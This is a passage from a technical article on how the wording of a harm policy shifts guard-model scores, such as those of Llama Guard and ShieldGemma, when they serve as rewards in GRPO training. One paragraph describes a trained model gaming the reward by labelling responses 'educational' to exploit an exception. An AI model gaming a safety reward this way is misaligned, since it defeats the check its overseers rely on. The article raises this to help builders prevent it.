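# How the wording of a harm policy changes guard-model scores used as rewards

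## How a written harm policy becomes a reward

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one alongside the main model to check what users type and what the chatbot answers. Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, is an early example. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team (people who probe a system for failures) had labelled. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024, *ShieldGemma*) built Google's ShieldGemma on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using mostly synthetic examples that human raters then labelled.

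Older moderation services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and the Perspective API, enforce one fixed set of rules, which was one reason Inan and colleagues gave for building an alternative. A guard model instead reads its rules from its prompt on every call. These written rules, which define what counts as a violation, are the harm policy. Its core is usually a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with or without definitions. Developers can therefore change the rules by editing the prompt instead of retraining the model. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) go further and reason from whatever policy a developer supplies at the moment of use. Li, Zhao and Xiao observe in *LPG* (2026) that users, organisations and regulators increasingly set the rules at that point.

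A guard model produces a probability as well as a label, so its output can also be used to train another model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make well-graded answers more likely. If the grade comes from a guard model, the wording of the harm policy is part of the scoring rule and influences what the other model learns to avoid.

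The word "policy" has two meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning, it is the standard name for the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm described below, uses the term "policy model". Zeng and colleagues use "safety policy" for written rules. "Off-policy" also has two meanings. Inan and colleagues use it for a test whose labels follow a different taxonomy, while in reinforcement learning it refers to training on responses from another model or an earlier version of the same one. Here, "harm policy" always means the written text, and "trained model" always means the model whose weights reinforcement learning updates.

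### What the guard model reads

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model. The prompt has the same four parts that Inan and colleagues listed for the first Llama Guard.

The prompt opens with an instruction to check either the user's or the chatbot's messages "according to our safety policy". The category list comes next, between two marker lines of ordinary text. Meta's example has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. The conversation follows the list. When grading a chatbot's response, the developer includes the user's message as context, but leaves the response out when grading the user's message. The prompt ends with the output format. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

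The developer can list the categories by name alone or with full descriptions, which Meta invites developers to rewrite for their own use. Given only the name "Specialized Advice", for example, the guard model has to rely on what it learned in training. Meta's description of the category covers any "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", so a correct answer to a tax question would count as a violation. The model card for Llama Guard 2 describes the category more broadly, adding responses that present dangerous activities or objects as safe.

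According to Google's *ShieldGemma* model page, the ShieldGemma prompt consists of a preamble that casts the model as "a policy expert", the user's message, optionally the chatbot's response, a single guideline, and a closing question on whether the text violates that guideline. The model's answer must start with "Yes" or "No". Google publishes two wordings of the guideline for each of four harm types (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information). In the wording for user messages, the text "shall not contain or seek generation of" the content in question, while in the wording for responses, the chatbot "shall not generate" it.

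Even with the official texts, a builder has to make choices. Google's sample prompt contains a short hate-speech guideline, about content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on a list of grounds. The table of guidelines on the same page has a longer version, with examples and explicit permission for positive references to protected groups. The model page puts the chatbot's response before the guideline, while Google's model card, *shieldgemma-2b*, puts the guideline first, as do Zeng and colleagues in their fine-tuning template. The sample code on the card also omits a separator line that the written template includes. These differences all change the model's input without changing what the rules mean.

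The two designs also combine categories differently. Llama Guard normally judges content against the whole list at once and gives one verdict. ShieldGemma gives one score per guideline, and Zeng and colleagues take the highest as the overall score, so adding a guideline can never lower it. When a single prompt holds all the categories, adding one might lower the score, because every added line becomes context for the whole judgement.

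### From two logits to one number

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. To score a text, a program runs the guard model on the complete prompt, stops at the position where the verdict belongs, and keeps only the logits of the two verdict tokens:

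p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

This p is the unsafe probability. For ShieldGemma, "Yes" takes the place of "unsafe" and "No" the place of "safe".

Suppose the logits are 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe". Their exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so p is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.731. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the score depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 3 gives 0.953, and a gap of −3 gives 0.047. The sample code on Google's model card prints 0.731 when it scores the request "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you" against the harassment guideline, which means the "Yes" logit was one unit above the "No" logit.

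Zeng and colleagues write the formula with two extra settings, a temperature T that divides the log-likelihoods and a constant α added to both exponentials. A T above 1 or a positive α pulls the score towards 0.5. They report their results with T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the plain formula above.

Reading the probability a guard model assigns to "unsafe" avoids the sampling noise in its written verdicts. LuisVasquezBSC illustrates this in *Tutorial*, a user's guide to scoring with Llama Guard 3. If the "unsafe" token has a probability of 60%, three sampled answers to the same prompt will be roughly two "unsafe" and one "safe". Google likewise intends ShieldGemma for what it calls scoring mode, and Zeng and colleagues strongly advise against using it as a chatbot.

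The score has to be read at the token where the model gives its verdict. For Llama Guard 2, Meta says to use the first token's probability as the "unsafe" probability. But LuisVasquezBSC found that Llama Guard 3 begins its answer with whitespace, so a program that reads the first position gets the probability of a line break. The tutorial fixes this by appending the whitespace to the prompt, which makes the verdict the next token. It then applies the softmax to the whole vocabulary instead of only the two verdict tokens. The two methods give nearly the same result as long as almost all the probability is on those two tokens. If 10% of it went elsewhere and the rest split evenly, the softmax would give 0.45 over the whole vocabulary and 0.50 over the two tokens. Someone comparing scores across harm policies should therefore use the same method throughout. When a guard model writes out its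 reasoning first, the verdict also depends on the particular reasoning it wrote.

### The harm policy as an input

The guard model computes the two logits from the whole prompt, which includes the harm policy. The score is therefore p(unsafe | text, harm policy), the probability of an "unsafe" verdict given both the text and the policy. The same response can get a different score under each harm policy.

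Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to classify text only by the categories it was given, so they altered its training examples in two ways. In some, they removed a random number of categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". The same text therefore appeared in training as unsafe under one list of categories and safe under another. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise the format.

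Llama Guard reads its harm categories from the prompt, so its evaluation could score a single category by including only that one. On a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy, Llama Guard with its original categories reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.837 (1 would be perfect). This rose to 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and to 0.872 with descriptions and two to four examples per category. The weights were identical in all three cases, so these modest gains came from the prompt alone.

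A guard model may still follow its instructions imperfectly and fall back on the harm categories it was trained on. *SingGuard* (2026) tested models on items that were unsafe only under the supplied rules. The general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B judged 38% of these items correctly, and the best variant of the SingGuard guard model judged 57% correctly. A guard model can also be too sensitive, changing its score when only the policy's phrasing has changed. Google warns on its model page that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive to the specific user-provided description of safety principles".

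### Two ways to turn the score into a reward

The simplest reward is r = 1 − p, where p is the guard model's probability that the response is unsafe. A response with p = 0.05 gets a reward of 0.95, and one with p = 0.60 gets 0.40.

The alternative is a pass/fail reward, which is 1 if p is below a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Deployed filters already work this way. Mozilla.ai's *ShieldGemma* wrapper, for instance, lets a prompt through when its score is under 0.5, unless the developer sets a different cut-off. How strict the reward is then depends on both the harm policy and the cut-off.

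Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained models with both forms, using 0.5 as the cut-off. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns only decisions with probabilities. Jev is a safety judge, a term that covers any model asked for a safety verdict, whether or not it was fine-tuned as a guard model. They gave Jev one question instead of a long taxonomy, asking whether the response "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society". In two further runs they used WildGuard, an open guard model, and computed p from its "yes" and "no" tokens as described above.

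Neither reward measures usefulness. A trained model that refused every request would score very well on both, so Lee and colleagues applied the harm score only to harmful prompts, which made up two fifths of the total. On the other prompts, they rewarded the trained model for not refusing.

### From rewards to weight updates

Lee and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical problems. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, often about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares responses to the same prompt with each other.

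One step goes as follows. The trained model samples a group of G responses to a prompt: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 8 in the runs of Lee and colleagues. A program places each response in the guard model's prompt, next to the same harm policy, and turns the resulting score into a reward. It then computes an advantage for each response i:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

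A positive advantage means that the response scored above the group's average. The optimiser makes every token of such a response more likely, and every token of a response with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model, and it penalises drift away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of training. In Lee and colleagues' setting, a run of 300 steps with 32 prompts per step contains 76,800 responses. The rewards for about two fifths of them depended on a single wording of the harm question.

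The two reward forms can treat the same response in opposite ways. Take four responses to one prompt and a cut-off of 0.5:

| Response | Unsafe probability p | Reward 1 − p | Advantage | Pass/fail reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.98 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.17 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | −1.56 | 0 | −1.73 |

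Response C passes the cut-off, so the pass/fail reward makes it more likely. When the reward is 1 − p, its score falls below the group's average and it becomes slightly less likely. The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is computed, which *OR Else* (2026) points out varies between implementations.

If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about safety from that prompt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) derives how often this happens when the reward is a safe/unsafe label. If each response is safe with probability s, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability 1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G. For G = 8, that is 57% when s = 0.9 and under 8% when s = 0.99. Fewer groups therefore provide a safety signal as the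 trained model becomes consistently safe or consistently unsafe.

Graded scores make groups with identical rewards less common but don't eliminate them. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with Jev's pass/fail reward, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts. The share was 70 to 75% with 1 − p and 72 to 74% with WildGuard's probabilities.

In the remaining groups, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that this division gives extra weight to prompts whose responses hardly vary in reward. Early in the Llama runs, the rewards in a group with any signal had a standard deviation of about 0.41 under pass/fail and 0.06 under 1 − p. After the division, both kinds of group have advantages of the same overall size, although Lee and colleagues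 call the pass/fail signal oversized. Under 1 − p, a difference of a few hundredths in the unsafe probability can therefore decide whether a response becomes more or less likely, and rewording the harm policy may be enough to cause such a difference.

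## Which parts of the policy text move the score

The writer of a harm policy chooses which categories to list, how fully to define them, and whether to add examples and exceptions. The guard model's training suggests how much each choice affects the score, though tests only partly support these predictions. If the training examples varied one part of the text and changed the labels to match, changing that part should change the score. If that part never varied, the model may have learned to ignore it.

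### Which categories to include

The original Llama Guard should respond to which categories the policy lists, because Inan and colleagues trained it on lists with some categories missing and adjusted the labels to match. But every list came from the same six-category taxonomy, so they never trained it on rewritten definitions.

Newer guard models are trained on more varied rules. For *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guard model from Alibaba, a larger model wrote new rules for existing training examples. These rules added a category, or widened or narrowed an existing one. The developers asked for some rules that reversed the original verdict and some that kept it, so that the label depended on the rule as well as the text. *SingGuard* also used labels that change with the active rules.

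Li and colleagues took texts that violated a known rule and deleted that rule from the list while keeping the others, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained on written rules, switched in only 36%. Deleting the whole list had a far larger effect. All three models then defaulted to "safe", and their F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell below 6%.

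Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about rules. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one guard model, and some of the remaining rules may have covered the same texts, which would make "unsafe" a defensible answer. Still, a builder who deletes a category from a harm policy cannot assume that the reward has stopped penalising it. Scoring a few dozen texts from that category with and without the entry would show whether the deletion changes a given guard model's scores.

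Adding a category far from the usual harms is also risky. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested how well Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models judged whether behaviour complied with supplied policies outside the harm categories they were trained on. Llama Guard 1, 3 and 4 had an accuracy of about 0.42 and an F1 of about 0.60. A program that always answered "violation" would get the same figures if 42% of the cases were violations. Llama Guard 2 had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.002, which is what a model gets by almost never answering "violation". A pass/fail reward from a model that behaved in either way would be nearly the same for every response, so the model being trained would learn almost nothing about the new rule.

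Models built for changing rules do better here, but they still miss violations. On Alibaba's own test of newly added e-commerce rules, YuFeng-XGuard caught 84% of violations and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 64%. For both models, about 99% of the content they flagged did break the rules. If these scores are used as rewards, training may penalize only the more obvious violations of a new category.

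According to Google's *Evaluating content safety with ShieldGemma and Hugging Face Transformers*, further fine-tuning on a new policy should work for all three sizes of ShieldGemma. Writing the policy into the prompt is an option only for the models larger than 2 billion parameters, and only with one policy at a time. A builder who uses the 2B model because it takes little compute to run thousands of times should therefore keep to the four built-in harm types or fine-tune it.

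### Bare names or full definitions

If the prompt gives only a category's name, the model has to rely on what it learned in training for the meaning. YuFeng-XGuard is designed to take its built-in categories by name alone, with descriptions only for added or changed ones. Llama Guard accepts categories with or without descriptions. A definition that matches the training should add little for the categories it was trained on, but for a new category the definition provides nearly all the information.

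Llama Guard did slightly better with OpenAI's categories in its prompt, but the new prompt included both category names and short descriptions, so we can't tell which of them produced the gain. The two taxonomies also divide harms differently. Llama Guard's has no separate guidance for harassment or for sexual content involving minors, and it puts hate and violence in one category where OpenAI has several. The result is for a 2023 model and is mainly of historical interest. Inan and colleagues also found that Llama Guard fine-tuned on a fifth of the ToxicChat dataset did about as well as plain Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it, so retraining on a new taxonomy took fairly little data even then.

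*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose among supplied answer options when an option's name doesn't match its definition. One of the models was Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues used as a reward. Each option had a short name, such as "yes", and a definition, such as "A human should inspect this run." The experiment swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions should then return the other name, which keeps its decision the same.

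Swapping the two names changed the decision of Laya, an open model, on 76.9% of 1,200 questions when the names were "yes" and "no", but on only 6.5% when they were "0" and "1". With "yes" and "no", the swap also reversed Laya's ranking of cases. The chance that it scored a true case above a false one fell from 93.8% to 23.2%, when random scoring would give 50%, so no choice of cut-off could repair the result. Jev changed 32.5% of its decisions with "yes" and "no" and 2.1% with "0" and "1". Running the same question twice changed at most 1.3% of decisions.

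Random strings such as "xg6a6" worked about as well as the digits, which suggests that neutral names can be an easy fix, but they don't work in every case. On questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters changed 52% of Laya's decisions and cut its accuracy from 56% to 28%.

Sun and colleagues tested answer options in tasks such as invoice checking, not harm categories or guard models, but a similar problem could arise with a harm policy. If a builder keeps the name "Specialized Advice" but narrows the definition to unlicensed investment tips, the score for an ordinary medical answer may stay high because the old name is still there. Renaming the category along with its definition would remove the conflict, but it would also lose whatever the model had learned under the old name.

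Alibaba's test of guard models, which used prompt instructions to widen or narrow existing categories, supports this. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 95% of the violations under the changed rules, but only 52% of the texts it flagged were violations. YuFeng-XGuard caught 89%, and 65% of the texts it flagged were violations. On the new e-commerce rules, the same models made almost no false alarms but missed more violations, so models seem to make different errors when a familiar category is edited than when an unfamiliar one is added. The figures combine widened and narrowed categories, so the cause is unclear.

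*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) went further and replaced familiar vocabulary with invented terms. It paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels. The basic level has about 16 independent rules per policy, the middle level adds exceptions and conditional requirements, and the top level restates the whole structure in invented terms that the policy defines. The main measure is the share of conversations for which a model identifies the violated rules exactly or nearly so. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judged one rule at a time, it scored 64.7% at the middle level and 27.2% at the top. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, fell from 69.9% to 32.1%. The top-level policies are also longer, so not all of the drop comes from the vocabulary. But even strong models evidently apply a defined term much less reliably when they cannot use its everyday meaning.

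Longer definitions help up to a point. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a general model prompted to stop coding assistants from leaking confidential data. The model classified 96.8% of 927 prompts correctly with the full written policy, 64.6% with a one-line version, and 61.4% with irrelevant text about as long as the full policy, so the gain came from the policy's content, not the prompt's length. *PL-Guard* (2026), a system that turns policies into logical rules, compared four levels of detail. Moving from a moderate to a detailed policy reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals, but a very detailed one brought no further gain and took longer to run. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the best length at 400 to 600 tokens, based on early testing, although the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens.

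### Examples and named entities

Llama Guard overtook OpenAI's moderation service on OpenAI's test set (0.872 against 0.856) when its prompt included examples. These included both unsafe texts and safe ones close to the boundary. OpenAI likewise recommends four to six short examples from just either side of the boundary. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring criteria for AI judges, reports that representative examples bring automated judges closer to human raters and that excessive complexity moves them further away.

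These results are about accuracy or agreement, but a reward depends on the score itself. The measure that Inan and colleagues used depends only on how a model ranks texts. If every unsafe probability doubled and the order stayed the same, the measure would not change.

One small public example does give the scores. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, celmore25 tested a rule for an imaginary bank assistant. The rule, headed "Competitors of JP Morgan", was that the conversation "should not engage with financial institutions that compete with JP Morgan". In the test conversation, a customer asks about savings rates, gets an answer, and then asks, "What about if I did that with goldman sachs?" Llama Guard 2 kept returning "safe".

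A member of Meta's Llama team replied with a longer version of the rule and the unsafe probabilities. The longer rule forbade mentioning competitors as well as engaging with them, and named Goldman Sachs, BOA and Citigroup as possible competitors. The team member also tried adding context to the end of the conversation, stating that Goldman Sachs competes with JP Morgan and that the conversation therefore engages with a competitor.

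| Prompt | Unsafe probability p | Log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)) | Reward 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 0.020 | −3.89 | 0.980 |
| Longer rule with named competitors | 0.148 | −1.75 | 0.852 |
| With context added to the conversation | 0.202 | −1.37 | 0.798 |

All three scores are below 0.5, so the verdict never changed, and a pass/fail reward with that cut-off would be 1 each time. The graded reward fell by 0.128 when the longer rule replaced the short one. The longer rule added 2.14 to the score's log-odds, which equal the gap between the two verdict logits if those tokens hold all the probability. The same addition would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.89. It is unknown whether another text's log-odds would change by the same amount, but an edit that has little effect on a score near 0 could have a much larger effect on one near 0.5.

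The longer rule introduced a stricter verb and a list of names at the same time, so it is hard to say which edit changed the score. The customer's question is a plain violation if the rule says "mention", but arguable if it says "engage with". The names supply a fact that the model would otherwise need to recall. It is unclear from the reply which version of the rule accompanied the added context, so the 0.202 could be a small increase from 0.148 or a large one from 0.020.

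The added context almost tells the model what verdict to give, yet the unsafe probability reached only 0.202. Meta replied that Llama Guard 2 may generalise poorly to categories unlike those in ordinary content moderation, and suggested fine-tuning or a different cut-off as alternatives to a better rule. With a cut-off of 0.1, the longer rule would have changed the verdict. This single example illustrates how a score can move, but not how far scores usually move. It also scores a user's message, whereas a reward would score a chatbot's response.

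### Exceptions

Some official guidelines already contain exceptions. Google's hate-speech guideline for ShieldGemma allows positive references to protected groups, and its guideline on sexual content permits medical terms and sex education. By contrast, under the original Llama Guard's self-harm category, if someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, every response counts as a violation except one that links to appropriate health resources. The guard model may have learned these clauses well, and the Alibaba test of narrowed and widened categories suggests that if a builder deletes or rewrites one, the model will often still follow the original too closely.

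New exceptions also cause errors. At the middle level of *SafePyramid*, where exceptions and conditions appear, exception rules were the largest source of mistakes for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation matched its condition, while missing other context that ruled it out. GPT-5.5's score on whole policies fell from 70.7% at the basic level to 56.8% at the middle level, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's fell from 56.8% to 12.1%. Longer policies and conditional rules contributed to both drops.

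A model trained with the guard model's score as its reward could exploit exceptions that the guard applies too readily. If the harm policy exempts "educational" content and the score falls whenever a response describes itself as educational, reinforcement learning will favour responses that add the label. Placing safe and unsafe examples of such responses next to the exception is one way to make it harder to satisfy with a phrase. OpenAI's guide also recommends listing allowed content in a separate section and stating explicitly which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

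### Strength of the verbs

Verbs such as "mention", "encourage" and "enable" determine how much a harm policy covers. The choice among "should", "shall" and "must" expresses how binding a rule is, and ought not to affect a yes-or-no verdict. The original Llama Guard's definition of criminal planning covers statements that "could help people plan or execute" a crime. In Meta's *Llama Guard 2* prompt guide and in its current definitions, the crime categories cover content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" a crime. A general explanation of how locks work could help a burglar, but few people would say it enables burglary. Swapping one phrase for the other therefore changes the threshold for a violation, even if the writer meant it as a style edit.

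Guard models see little variation in verbs such as "should" and "must" during training if their developers use one set of definitions throughout. ShieldGemma's guidelines all use "shall not", and Llama Guard 2's definitions all use "should not". Guard models are probably somewhat sensitive to any departure from the phrase they were trained on, but there is little direct evidence on single verbs. In its guide, OpenAI advises against "generally" and "usually" because they can lead to false positives or confusion. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested general models that judge the behaviour of AI agents, and found that rewriting a policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that flip when the same policy is rerun. Changing "should" to "must" might have a similar effect on a guard model.

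### One prompt for all categories or one call per rule

The last choice is between one shared prompt, as in Llama Guard, and one call per rule with the highest score taken, as in ShieldGemma. With separate calls, the guarantee that an added rule cannot lower the score follows from the maximum. Let p_k be the unsafe probability under rule k. The overall score with K rules is

s_K = max(p_1, ..., p_K)

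and adding another rule gives

s_(K+1) = max(s_K, p_(K+1)) ≥ s_K

When each rule is scored in its own prompt and the overall score s is the highest rule score, adding a rule cannot lower s, because the existing prompts and their scores stay the same. If three rules score 0.12, 0.30 and 0.08, s is 0.30. A fourth rule that scores 0.22 leaves s at 0.30, while one that scores 0.45 raises it to 0.45. The reward, 1 − s, therefore stays the same or falls when a rule is added. Deleting a rule cannot raise s, but rewording one can raise or lower it.

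When all categories share one prompt, adding a category can lower the score. Suppose the "unsafe" logit is 0.2 above the "safe" one, which gives a score of 0.55. If the added text changes that difference to −0.3, the score drops to 0.43 and the verdict changes to "safe", even though the policy is now stricter. Llama Guard's training with dropped categories makes this reversal less likely but does not rule it out.

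Taking the maximum causes false alarms to accumulate. If each of 14 rules wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and the errors are independent, about 25% of harmless texts will trigger at least one rule. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower. *GLiGuard* (2026) shows the effect with a classifier that marks a prompt as unsafe if any of several signals flags it. Adding harm categories to a general safety signal raised the average F1 from 87.0 to 87.7. Adding a jailbreak detector as well lowered the average to 87.3, because the detector caught more unsafe prompts but also raised more false alarms on borderline ones.

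Guard models often apply individual rules more accurately when each rule is checked in a separate call. OpenAI warns in its guide of "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" when gpt-oss-safeguard reads several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once, and the smaller one 43.6%. The scoring is strict, since one wrong label makes the whole text count as an error. If errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

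In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's average over the three levels rose from 23.6% with the whole policy to 52.4% with one rule per call. The separate calls had an advantage because the researchers had already gathered the exceptions and conditions relevant to each rule. The basic level is a fairer comparison because its rules do not interact. At that level, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b improved from 56.8% to 65.3% with separate calls, while GPT-5.5 fell from 70.7% to 64.5%. Splitting the policy seems to help guard models more than the strongest general models.

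The writer of a shared prompt must also choose the order of the rules. When Li and colleagues reversed and shuffled the rules, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the accuracy of GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that reasons before answering, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning kept its accuracy, but its verdicts on individual texts agreed across orders only 89% of the time. A comparison of two harm policies in a shared prompt therefore needs a fixed order or an average over several orders.

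Calling the guard model separately for each rule takes more compute and can change what a rule means. In Lee and colleagues' setting, about 30,700 responses per run needed a harm score, so 14 rules would require about 430,000 calls. The original Llama Guard's definition of criminal planning applies only when a text does not fit "any of the other harm types above". If the prompt contains no other harm types, that condition refers to nothing, and the category may cover far more than its writer intended. ShieldGemma avoids this problem because Google trained it on one harm type at a time, with guidelines that stand alone.

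As a middle option, *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model to read a list of policies in one prompt and write a separate verdict for each. On policies from 20 categories held out of training, the model reached an F1 of 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 with it. On the same test, Llama Guard 3 scored 73.7, ShieldGemma-9B 71.2 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b up to 86.7. Unlike a single score for the whole list, separate verdicts show which rule a response broke. They still don't guarantee that adding a rule can only raise the score, because every policy in the list is part of the context for every verdict.

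## Measuring how far rewording moves the score

A builder can word a harm policy in many ways without changing what it covers, but the reward will use only one wording. To see how much the scores depend on that choice, the builder can score the same texts under several wordings and compare the results. This test needs no human labels or training run. Scoring 500 texts under 10 wordings takes 5,000 calls to the guard model, about a sixth of the number of harm scores in one of Lee and colleagues' runs.

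### Setting up the test

Only the wording should change between measurements, while the texts, the guard model's weights, the verdict tokens and the position where the program reads them stay fixed. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) required a one-letter verdict, U or S, as the first token for every prompt, and reports a check that each letter is a single token for every model tested. If one wording asked for "unsafe" and another for "U", a difference in scores could come from the label instead of the instructions.

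The rewordings must keep the same categories, definitions and exceptions. Replacing "could help" with "enables" changes the threshold, so it belongs in a different test.

The texts should be answers from the model that will be trained, to the prompts it will see in training, because other texts may mislead. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between Llama Guard 3's confidence and its accuracy on answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The average gap was 17 percentage points for answers written by one chatbot and 37 for answers written by another. They also replaced chatbot answers with a blank space. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank answers a 63% probability of being safe after a harmless user message, but only 16% after a harmful one. A test on answers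 to harmless questions may therefore reveal little about scores on harmful prompts.

Write p_ik for the unsafe probability of text i under wording k, with K wordings in all. The spread for one text is its standard deviation across wordings:

μ_i = (1/K) Σ_k p_ik

σ_i = √[ (1/K) Σ_k (p_ik − μ_i)² ]

Averaging σ_i over the texts gives one number for the whole test. A graded reward of 1 − p has the same spread, since subtracting scores from 1 doesn't change the distances between them.

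A pass/fail reward changes only when a score crosses the cut-off, so the suitable measure is the flip rate, the share of texts whose verdict differs between two wordings. For more than two wordings, Weng and colleagues use a disagreement rate, which is the share of a text's verdicts that are in the minority. With 15 wordings, this rate ranges from 0, when all verdicts agree, to 7/15 (about 0.47), when they split 8 to 7.

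The overall unsafe rate is the share of texts that one wording labels unsafe. It is the easiest figure to compute and the one that safety benchmarks usually report, but it can hide flips. Suppose a rewording turns a share a of the texts from safe to unsafe and a share b from unsafe to safe. Then

flip rate = a + b

change in unsafe rate = a − b

The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the change in the unsafe rate, and it can be much larger.

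Some of the change in score may be jitter, meaning variation between runs of the identical prompt. A score read from a single pass through the guard model should have almost none, but a verdict that follows sampled reasoning can have more. *Ajar* (2026), a test of defences for AI agents, measured jitter by running the original prompts a second time. Separately, it reworded the user's prompt for every task, keeping names, amounts and file names intact. It then subtracted the change seen in the repeat run from the change seen after rewording. For one defence, the repeat run changed the score more than rewording did, so none of the change could be attributed to wording.

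If the jitter between repeats is independent of the wording, subtracting its variance from the variance across wordings gives the variance due to wording. If a text's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across wordings and 0.06 across repeats, the standard deviation due to wording is √(0.10² − 0.06²), or 0.08.

### How an average can hide the movement

Here are five invented texts, scored under three wordings of the same harm policy:

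| Text | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Average score | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.472 | |
| Unsafe rate at a cut-off of 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | |

Going from wording A to wording B moves four of the five scores by 0.22 or more. These changes barely show in the bottom two rows, where the average score changes by less than 0.01 and the unsafe rate stays the same. Texts 3 and 4 swap verdicts, which makes the flip rate 40%. Wording B also reverses the order of texts 1 and 2, and of texts 3 and 4. If texts 1 and 2 were answers to the same prompt, GRPO would favour text 1 under wording A and text 2 under wording B.

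Wordings A and C are nearly interchangeable. Their scores for the same text never differ by more than 0.06, and switching between them changes no verdicts. Wording B causes most of the spread. The standard deviations don't show this, so it helps to compare the wordings in pairs as well.

### How far single scores move

Weng and colleagues ran this test on seven general-purpose vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had 4 to 30 billion parameters and came from five families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The inputs were 2,037 images from the UnsafeBench test set and 4,031 image-question pairs from another, HoliSafe-Bench.

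Each model classified every input under 15 prompts. Five required only the letter U or S, five allowed a short explanation after the letter, and five allowed an explanation in a set format. One prompt in the first group instructed the model to decide whether the image and question together were unsafe or safe, while another began "Binary safety classification for the image-query pair". The researchers computed the unsafe probability from the logits of U and S, as for a guard model.

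The standard deviation of one input's scores across prompts averaged 0.16 for the steadiest combination of model and test set and 0.30 for the least steady. Numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so in the worst case the scores for a single image under different prompts were about as scattered as random numbers.

The permitted output format had little to do with it. For three groups of five prompts, the variance of an input's scores splits exactly into two parts:

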